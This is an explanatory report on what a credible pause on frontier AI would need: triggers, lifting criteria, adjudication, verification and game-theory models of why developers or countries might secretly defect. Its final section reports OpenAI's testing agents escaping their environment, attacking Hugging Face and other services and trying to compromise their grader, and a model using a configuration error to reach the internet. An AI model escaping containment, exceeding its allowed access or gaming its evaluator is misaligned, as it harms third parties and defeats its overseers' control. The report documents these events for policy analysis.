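# What Would Make a Pause on Frontier AI Credible: Triggers, Lifting Criteria, Adjudication and the Incentive to Defect

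## What is a pause on frontier AI, and what would it have to specify?

A pause on frontier AI is an agreed, temporary stop to some defined part of the development of the most capable AI systems. "Frontier" covers those systems and the few companies able to build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Supporters of a pause want to give researchers time to learn how to keep such systems under control, and governments and the public time to decide what they want from them. Nobody had signed such an agreement by the start of December 2026, though OpenAI and Anthropic had each postponed some of their own work.

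A pause on frontier AI could mean several things, because a company builds a model in stages and could halt any one of them while continuing the others.

### The stages of building a model

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers run enormous amounts of text, code and other data through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. The model acquires its basic abilities in this stage, which takes more money and time than any other, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

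Next the company applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. A company can repeat this on a model it has already pretrained, so a rule against new pretraining runs would still let it improve its existing models.

Then employees use the model inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months before customers get access, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Release comes last. The company can give customers access over the internet, which it can later cut off. If it publishes the weights (an "open-weight" model), anyone can download the model and run it, and the company can't take those copies back.

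Every stage runs on compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. Some people who want a pause start with chips because they are physical and few firms make the best ones. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, described one such plan to Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and would make chips that handle only inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. People could keep using the AI they have, but nobody could practically train its successor.

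A pause could mean no new pretraining, no further reinforcement learning, no use of AI to do AI research, no release, or no new training chips. Companies that say they have paused usually mean one of these. For example, when Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, it kept running smaller research experiments, which UA.News reports it expected to make up part of the lost time.

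### Recursive self-improvement

Most of the current interest in a pause comes from worry about the third stage, in which a company's models help to build the next ones. In the extreme form of that process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own more capable successors with little or no human involvement. As *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts, I. J. Good argued as early as 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence.

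The best-known recent account of how far the automation of AI development has gone is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published in June 2026. By their figures, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though they say this almost certainly overstates the real gain because lines of code measure only quantity. They also describe a fixed test in which Claude has to make a small training program run faster. The best model achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speedup by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

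The models' weak spot is judging what to work on. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would have done next. A second copy of Claude judged the answers and preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models came out ahead only about 20% of the time. The second result seems more relevant to whether people have become dispensable. Favaro and Clark also say that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and may never.

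Outsiders disagree about how significant this is. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the code figures are evidence of a helpful technology but not of "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, later reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That is a real acceleration, but still a long way from a closed loop.

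This matters for a pause because AI development could speed up. Favaro and Clark argue that if AI did the research, compute alone would set the pace of progress, and the small faults in how today's models behave could compound from one generation to the next. People would have less time to notice a problem in one model before the next was built on it, and less time to negotiate a stop.

### Pause, pacing, ban and delay

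Pacing is the milder idea, and the one that most company leaders prefer. It means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align their models, which means getting them to behave as people intend, and independent evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei has since urged Congress to require one form of pacing, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers can use their latest models to train future ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

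Unlike a pause, a permanent ban has no end. The difference shrinks as the pause gets longer. Holliday calls his ten-year chip plan temporary but durable, and a company founded to build new models might see little difference between it and a ban.

Delaying a release is a separate measure, in which the company finishes the model and keeps it from the public during testing but can use it internally. ChinaTalk declines to call this pacing, because the company's capabilities grow as fast as before. Reporters easily confuse it with delaying pretraining, which comes months earlier in development and slows progress far more when delayed. The Business Times opened its account of Anthropic's November decision by saying that the company had delayed a model's release, and only further down said that it had delayed pretraining.

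Even the people proposing these measures don't keep them entirely separate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", by which he means a halt to the whole field. But the essay also calls for a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A developer that reached such a threshold would have to stop until its safeguards caught up, which is a pause with starting and ending conditions, at least for that model.

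Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants something close to that halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the lead. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so no country can do it alone.

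### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statement

The first prominent call for a pause came in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter to all AI labs. They asked the labs to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This minimum length did not depend on what researchers learned during the pause.

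No lab stopped, and OpenAI and Google traded the record for the most capable model through 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one capability score, finds that the frontier score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without the newer step-by-step "reasoning" training. According to Nautilus, the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

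Amodei now says that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time. He argues that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He is not a neutral judge, since he runs a company that would have had to pause. Still, his objection is a fair test for any pause, because a pause is more useful if the parties know what they are waiting for.

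Favaro and Clark took up the question again in June 2026, and their text sets the terms for most of the present debate. They think it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. In their view, a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, and each lab would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. A credible pause would also have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

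They acknowledge that the second requirement, verification, is hard to meet. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment that has many innocent purposes. Even detecting a breach, a lower standard than proving that everyone complies, is harder than with other technologies, and a lab that continued in secret could take the lead. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that verification is possible. But they add that such regimes took decades to build and that AI does not allow that much time.

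Anthropic's promise in this text is narrower than some headlines suggested. If verification systems existed, the company writes, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a forecast of the company's behaviour with two conditions and no date or capability threshold. If every lab took the same position, none would slow down until someone had built the verification systems, so the promise's value depends on the work put into building them. The company undertook to research verification but declined to pledge a pause on its own, arguing that this would change who leads and accomplish much less.

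The timing of Anthropic's call for a pause drew suspicion. Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) points out that the company had filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing the week before. In February it had also scrapped its commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and put the chance of any slowdown at zero. These are reasons to discount the promise, but the list of requirements would be the same whoever had written it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* made the more useful criticism that there were no means of checking rivals, no agreed thresholds and no body with the standing to call a pause.

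Support for building tools to slow AI development has grown. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither the statement nor the endorsements were an agreement to stop.

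### Who would have to take part

The American developers at or near the frontier are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The closest Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. To meet Favaro and Clark's requirement that a pause involve several countries, it would in practice have to include the United States and China.

Amodei says American companies are usually a few months apart at most and usually lead Chinese models by no more than six months to a year, which is why he calls a six-week delay "substantial", ABC News reports. Independent measurements of the gap with China mostly fall within his range. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), an evaluation by the US government's testing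 centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. The centre and its British counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says that the gap between the US and China has "effectively closed", that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's top model led by just 2.7% in March, as Business Today (2026) reports. The findings probably conflict partly because they use different measures, since a lead of a few per cent in score can still take months to make up. Estimates in months are more useful for assessing a pause, and two separate sets of tests put the lead at seven or eight months. The gap may have narrowed lately,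 though. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, an area where Chinese firms are strong, have lagged closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026.

All of these figures rest on public release dates, which probably makes the followers look closer than they are. American companies hold finished models for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead, which is the author's own guess. The same article also considers how far behind China would be if it could not learn from American work, using an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, removes about half of that lead. These numbers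 are rough and based on scarce evidence, but they mean that a follower seven months behind today might not catch up within seven months of the leader stopping, because it would have less to copy.

Any agreement among these companies and their governments would need six terms: the trigger, the lifting criterion, the adjudicator, the scope, the verification, and what happens to a party that cheats or walks out. Favaro and Clark name the first three, and their demands for equal conditions and for checks supply the scope and the verification, but they do not discuss what happens to a party that breaks or leaves the agreement.

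- Trigger: the condition that, once met, starts the pause.
- Scope: which activities stop, at which developers, and above what size.
- Verification: the checks by which each party establishes that the others are complying.
- Lifting: the condition that relaxes or ends the pause.
- Adjudication: who decides whether a trigger, a lifting criterion or a breach has occurred.
- Breach and exit: what a party loses if it cheats, and what the others may do if it leaves.

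## Why would a developer or a country secretly carry on?

A pause raises the reward for breaking it, because a developer can gain ground on rivals that have stopped just by continuing, whereas in a race it would have to outpace them. A developer or country with no wish to cheat may also carry on in secret because it suspects others of doing so.

A company that secretly kept working during a pause would gain commercially, because it would have a better product than its rivals when the pause ended. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". The incentive may be weaker between companies in different countries than between those in the same market. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to cost American labs money but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese labs. A government would gain military and economic power by carrying on, and most of the formal work on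 cheating concerns governments.

### Two parties that can stop or continue

Suppose two parties, A and B, can each stop or continue. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A continues** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 6 by stopping too and 10 by continuing. If B continues, A gets nothing by stopping and 2 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing. The same is true of B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both continue and get 2 each, when they could each have had 6 by stopping.

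The incentives change if the other payoffs stay the same but getting ahead alone is worth 5 instead of 10, perhaps because a party that rushed ahead would be likely to lose control of what it built. A now prefers to stop if B stops, but still prefers to continue if B continues, since 2 is better than nothing. This is an assurance game, in which each party would rather stop if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, it has to think the other is at least two-thirds likely to stop.

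An assurance game is much easier to turn into a treaty than a prisoner's dilemma, because the checks only have to reassure parties that already want to comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, the checks have to catch parties that don't want to comply, and the penalties have to be severe enough to deter them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how hostile the two countries are. A country that pauses to work on safety loses security whenever the other keeps going, so both cut safety to the minimum. The reasoning is that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one. But the formula leaves out the harm that an uncontrolled system would do to both countries, so the dilemma largely results from the formula's assumptions.

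*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds that harm to the game. Two states each either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. It varies how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, how much of that benefit goes to the winner alone, how far ahead the leader is, and how sure anyone can be that superintelligence is possible.

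When the two states are evenly matched and a catastrophe would do them little harm, both race, even if they know that the race will probably end badly. If the harm would be greater, they face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause as long as the other does. If it would be very great, both pause without any promises. The leader may also pause out of caution while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing sensible in a wider range of cases, because neither side can count on winning a race. So whether a pause is stable depends heavily on governments' beliefs, which can differ.

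### How likely does detection have to be?

In a prisoner's dilemma the parties need some way to make cheating a bad bet. Let W be the value of an advance that nobody detects in time, C the value of mutual restraint, and D what the cheat is left with if the others do catch it. If the chance of timely detection is p, a cheat can expect (1 − p) × W + p × D. Cheating does not pay when that is no more than C, which rearranges to:

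p ≥ (W − C) / (W − D)

With W = 10, C = 6 and D = 2, the others need at least a 0.5 chance of catching a cheat in time. If W alone rises to 14, they need 0.67. These numbers are also illustrative, but in general a bigger prize requires better checks. If W is no greater than C, the required chance is zero, and the parties are in the assurance game.

Changing D or C would also help. With W back at 10, a harsher response to cheating that cuts D from 2 to 0 lowers the required chance from 0.5 to 0.4. If the pause instead does the parties more good, so that C rises from 6 to 8, the required chance falls to 0.25. Proposals for a pause tend to concentrate on inspections and penalties, but in this example making the pause more useful helps more than making penalties harsher.

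Checks can also lower W. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that good verification makes defecting worth less, because it stops a defector from building a large lead before the others react. This answers critics who often say that AI agreements would be unstable because each state would gain too much by defecting. The paper prefers checks on compliance to chips that enforce the rules themselves, because a state that had secretly learned to unlock its chips could pull ahead while the others were still learning to unlock theirs.

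Everything here turns on the word "timely". A government that discovers a secret programme after it has succeeded has learned something but deterred nobody.

### How long would a leader that stopped stay ahead?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a November working paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how much time there is. It is the most detailed attempt so far to connect the game to the mechanics of AI development.

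His model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The model starts when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering (capability 0) and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field (capability 1). At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. ChinaTalk calls diffusion "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese labs distill American models, read researchers' blog posts, benefit from espionage, and buy the datasets and training environments that American labs paid top prices for a few months earlier.

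In Gan's model the follower's speed is a + δG. Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down towards a. If a is constant, the time the follower needs to draw level is:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

This catch-up time is longer than the lead itself because the follower was advancing partly by copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. The more it relied on copying, the longer it takes. A follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader must have been getting about 80% of its speed from copying. If all its progress had come from its own research at a steady pace, it would catch up in six months.

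Gan takes the 12 months as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and solves for the amount of diffusion that would produce it. In the full version, where research accelerates as models improve, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Suppose both countries now freeze their capabilities, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep building data centres, if only to serve customers, and in Gan's model compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so research capacity doubles every year.

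A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause begins at the same capability level as one that started on the first day, but with twice the research capacity. It would reach the leader's frozen position in 8.61 months instead of 12. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.74 months. An observer comparing the two countries' best models over those two years would see no change, yet the leader would have lost more than half of its time to react.

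That time is the response window, which is the catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart its own work. Gan uses it in a game like the one above. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other advances 0.6. A country that detects cheating restarts, which leads to an open race and leaves the cheat with 1.0. The deterrence condition then gives a minimum detection probability of (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

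The less time the countries have to catch the follower cheating, the more monitoring they need for a 32% chance of detection. With 12 months, their monitoring must be good enough to find a secret programme about once every 31 months on average. With six months, they need twice as much. Both countries pay for the monitoring, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 gives a 32% chance of detection as long as the window is at least 6.89 months, which he calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries.

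Cooperation is "supportable" up to month 18.9 only in the sense that complying is each country's best choice if it expects the other to comply. If it expects the other to race, racing is still its best choice. A 32% chance of being caught is enough for deterrence, but it leaves a determined cheat with a 68% chance of success. The checks work by making cheating unattractive on average, so they rely on governments judging the gamble by its average outcome. Limiting the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start, which is over three times what either country in the example would pay for.

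The date moves a great deal when Gan changes the inputs:

| Change from the main example | Cooperation supportable until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, verifiably | month 25.5 |
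| The follower has as much compute as the leader, six months behind | never |
| Equal compute and capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | month 12.4 |

The cost of monitoring matters most. If monitoring cost half as much, there would be a limit of 31.8 months only because Gan's pause lasts 36 months. Near the end of the pause, the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up.

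Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. The two countries would commit to equal safety work, and the follower's would improve the most. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, which raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and shrinks the critical window to 5.44 months. With that small increase in payoff, the agreement lasts more than six months longer.

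Equal compute makes a follower harder to deter. If a follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it does all of its own research, so it doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could begin at the assumed price, but one could at half that price. If the two also have equal capabilities, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, and an agreement can hold only if a short lead isn't enough to win.

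Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group that proposes a "hardwired pause", describes a pause that includes limits on chips. The plan is much like Holliday's, which would also phase out the training chips already in use. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, its catch-up time would stay at 12 months or more, and in Gan's terms the clock would not run. The pause would then depend on controlling the chip factories.

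### What Gan assumes and what anyone has measured

Few of these numbers are statistical estimates, and Gan labels each one accordingly. The 18-month takeoff, six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are targets from the AI Futures Project's example. Compute growth and its effect on research speed are assumptions. Gan fits the diffusion rate so that the model hits the targets, and he describes the 81% as "model-implied, not directly measured". The value of winning and the price of monitoring are illustrative and not based on evidence. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked the output himself.

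The lag in Gan's model is about right, since Epoch AI's average for Chinese models is seven months, but the follower's own research looks too slow. At equal capability, it runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so this pace corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. ChinaTalk's figure of a 16-fold compute advantage for the top American labs would give the Chinese labs about 6%, and so about a quarter of the American pace. In Gan's nearest case, a follower at 27% would take 9.1 months to catch up at the start, and cooperation can be sustained only until month 8. The comparison is rough because it treats each country's labs as a single programme, but month 8 looks like a better guess for the United States and China than month 18.9.

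Gan also assumes that a follower wins by catching up with the frozen leader, but in his own simulation that isn't enough to finish first. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the whole 36 months, but then has nobody to copy. The leader restarts and reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. A secret advance therefore helps the follower only if it can do something important with a temporary lead.

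The gains from pausing depend on assumptions too. In the simulation, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7%, compared with 80% if both countries race, assuming the danger from both programmes ends when the first country finishes. If the follower instead completes its programme with its weaker safety work, the chance of catastrophe with a pause is 79%.

The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust than the date. The window shrinks in every variant that has one, and doubling the length of the takeoff moves the last supportable month only from 18.9 to 19.1.

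### Is the lead a prize?

All of these games depend on W, the value of getting ahead, and both governments talk as if it were very large. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). An essay in Lawfare describes the fear behind such statements, which is that if the winner gained unassailable military dominance, second place could mean annihilation in a war. But the essay argues that the race is misguided.

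Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a month before the company called for the option of a pause, argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. It would also speed up military research and weapons development. For example, the company argues that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

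Anthropic adds that Chinese labs take less care. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of last year, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it gains from any policy that holds them back. But its concern about repression doesn't depend on its motives, and it cites China's existing use of AI for censorship and surveillance as evidence. Anthropic also says the competition has no finish line after which one side has conclusively won, which weakens its argument. If that is right, a lead of a few months would be worth less than the word "race" suggests, and W would be smaller.

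The opposing view is that nobody wins a race to build a system that nobody can control. Roussel and colleagues call the harm from such a system a public cost, because it would fall on both the country that built it and its rival, and they allow that it could exceed anything the winner gained. The same worry underlies the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

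Gan's formulas show how each belief affects the game. In his main example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control of the technology is worth a further 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance.

If both governments were more afraid of the other winning, so that control was worth 8 instead of 4, the required chance of timely detection would rise from 32% to 50%. Each country would pay more for monitoring because it would also have more to lose in a race, but the critical window would still lengthen to about 8.9 months, and cooperation could no longer be sustained from around month 11. If control stayed at 4 but a lone advance had a 34% chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 20%, a successful secret advance would be worth 2.5, the same as cooperating. Above 34%, a government that trusted the other side to stop would have no reason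 to cheat, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

A shift of 14 percentage points in a number that nobody can measure is enough to change the game, which helps explain why informed people disagree so sharply about whether a pause is possible. People who think control is the main prize are describing a different game from people who think a lone advance would probably end in disaster, and both groups describe their own game correctly.

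Greater fear of a race does not always make a pause easier to sustain, however. Gan reruns the game with the AI Futures Project's much higher risk estimates, which give an open race an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would rather wait than restart, because restarting means joining a race that will probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter cheating, however good the monitoring. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. If the risks are much milder, with a 28% chance of catastrophe in a race, cooperating brings so little benefit that the agreement lasts only a few days.

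Roussel and colleagues think that governments are moving towards the view that would support a moratorium, and they cite expert statements, government actions and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They concede that room for a moratorium is currently limited. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published both the *Statement on Superintelligence* and the 2023 letter. Much of the evidence also concerns the views of scientists and the public, but the payoffs that matter are those of the decision-makers in Washington and Beijing. After their September summit, the two governments agreed that people must keep control of AI, but the dialogue they set up restrains neither side. For now, it seems safer to plan for a prisoner's dilemma.

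Pursuing the prize can also provoke an attack before anyone has won it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state on its way to a decisive advantage and a rival that can attack first. If the rival expects the leader to use the advantage to threaten the rival's sovereignty, it has a reason to start a war before that happens, so the leader gains by convincing the rival that it won't. A secret advance during a pause would instead add to the rival's fear, so a country deciding whether to cheat should reduce W to account for the risk of a preventive attack.

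### Could a wider lead make restraint affordable?

If the danger in stopping is that a rival catches up, a bigger lead should make stopping safer. American export controls already limit China's access to the best chips and the machines for making them. Anthropic wants the government to close the loopholes and block the large-scale copying of American models' outputs, and it says acting now could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects safety talks with China to go best from that position, and it thinks a neck-and-neck race would make companies and governments on both sides less careful. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend the lead, to have more time to manage risk and more leverage in negotiations.

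The case that the controls work is reasonably strong. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and it reports that executives at China's top labs say the chip shortage is their main constraint.

Gan's model suggests that tighter chip controls would delay a follower only modestly. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and slowing its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. These results assume that the follower makes most of its progress by copying, and chip controls would slow it more if it did more of its own research. But if the assumption is even roughly right, better security at American labs would help more than further limits on chips.

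The labs have started making their models harder to copy. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the amount of data copiers harvest by 90% to 99%. The protection is weakest in programming, because a copier can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, test whether the code works, and train on the results. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

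Slowing down limits diffusion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that if American companies had weaker models, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and steal. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and would probably keep its lead.

Gan's results support this up to a point. A leader keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in his calibration takes only about 0.85% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. But at that share the follower ends up just behind, and the leader has almost no time to respond to a sudden advance. How a country slows down also matters. A cap on monthly risk slows the leader most when its models are most dangerous. This lowers the risk from its own programme, but it also lets the follower catch up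 at that stage, and the chance of a catastrophe in either country rises from 80% to 97%.

Analysts disagree about how far chip controls can hold China back. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as incredibly inventive with far less computing power, and warns that the American lead in safety testing is not guaranteed either. ChinaTalk replies that labs with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find more improvements, and that Chinese efficiency gains reach American labs as well. ChinaTalk's argument seems stronger on the size of the lead, but it is less reassuring about a secret programme, which could keep its discoveries to itself.

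The larger difficulty is that a wide lead may give the follower less reason to sign. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. But widening the gap until China gives up hope may not make a deal easier. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States would have to threaten China's trade to get one.

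Gan's game shows the same problem. His main example gives each country an even chance of gaining control if the agreement collapses into an open race, which is generous to a follower that is six months behind. If the leader's chance is 55%, the pause is worth less to the follower and cheating is worth relatively more, and the last month in which the pause can be sustained falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60% it falls to 2.9. Export controls that add a month or two to the follower's catch-up time could easily shift the odds by that much, so they may leave the United States freer to pause on its own while making an agreement with China harder to keep.

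## What happened when companies paused on their own or made joint promises?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work in 2026 without waiting for a rival or a government to act. In every case the company chose when to stop, what to stop and when to restart.

| Pause | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
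| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Products already on sale |
| Anthropic, August | Several weeks | Higher-risk training environments and external hacking tests | Lower-risk environments |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research projects and product releases |

### OpenAI's two pauses

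In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Most ran on an unreleased research model. The agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

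OpenAI says it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. It also halted some frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training of Astra, its next flagship, while it tightened isolation and monitoring. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. It held back the larger reinforcement learning runs, which were meant for later versions of Astra, and restarted the biggest on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

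By 7 August OpenAI was also holding Astra back because of its hacking ability, although Astra had taken no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking. OpenAI stressed to reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

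Outsiders could confirm the attack because Hugging Face had detected the break-in itself. They had only OpenAI's account of the pause, and OpenAI disclosed the two-week length on 18 August, after the pause had ended.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused more of its work than it had in the summer. According to Press Trust of India, the company said it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks later.

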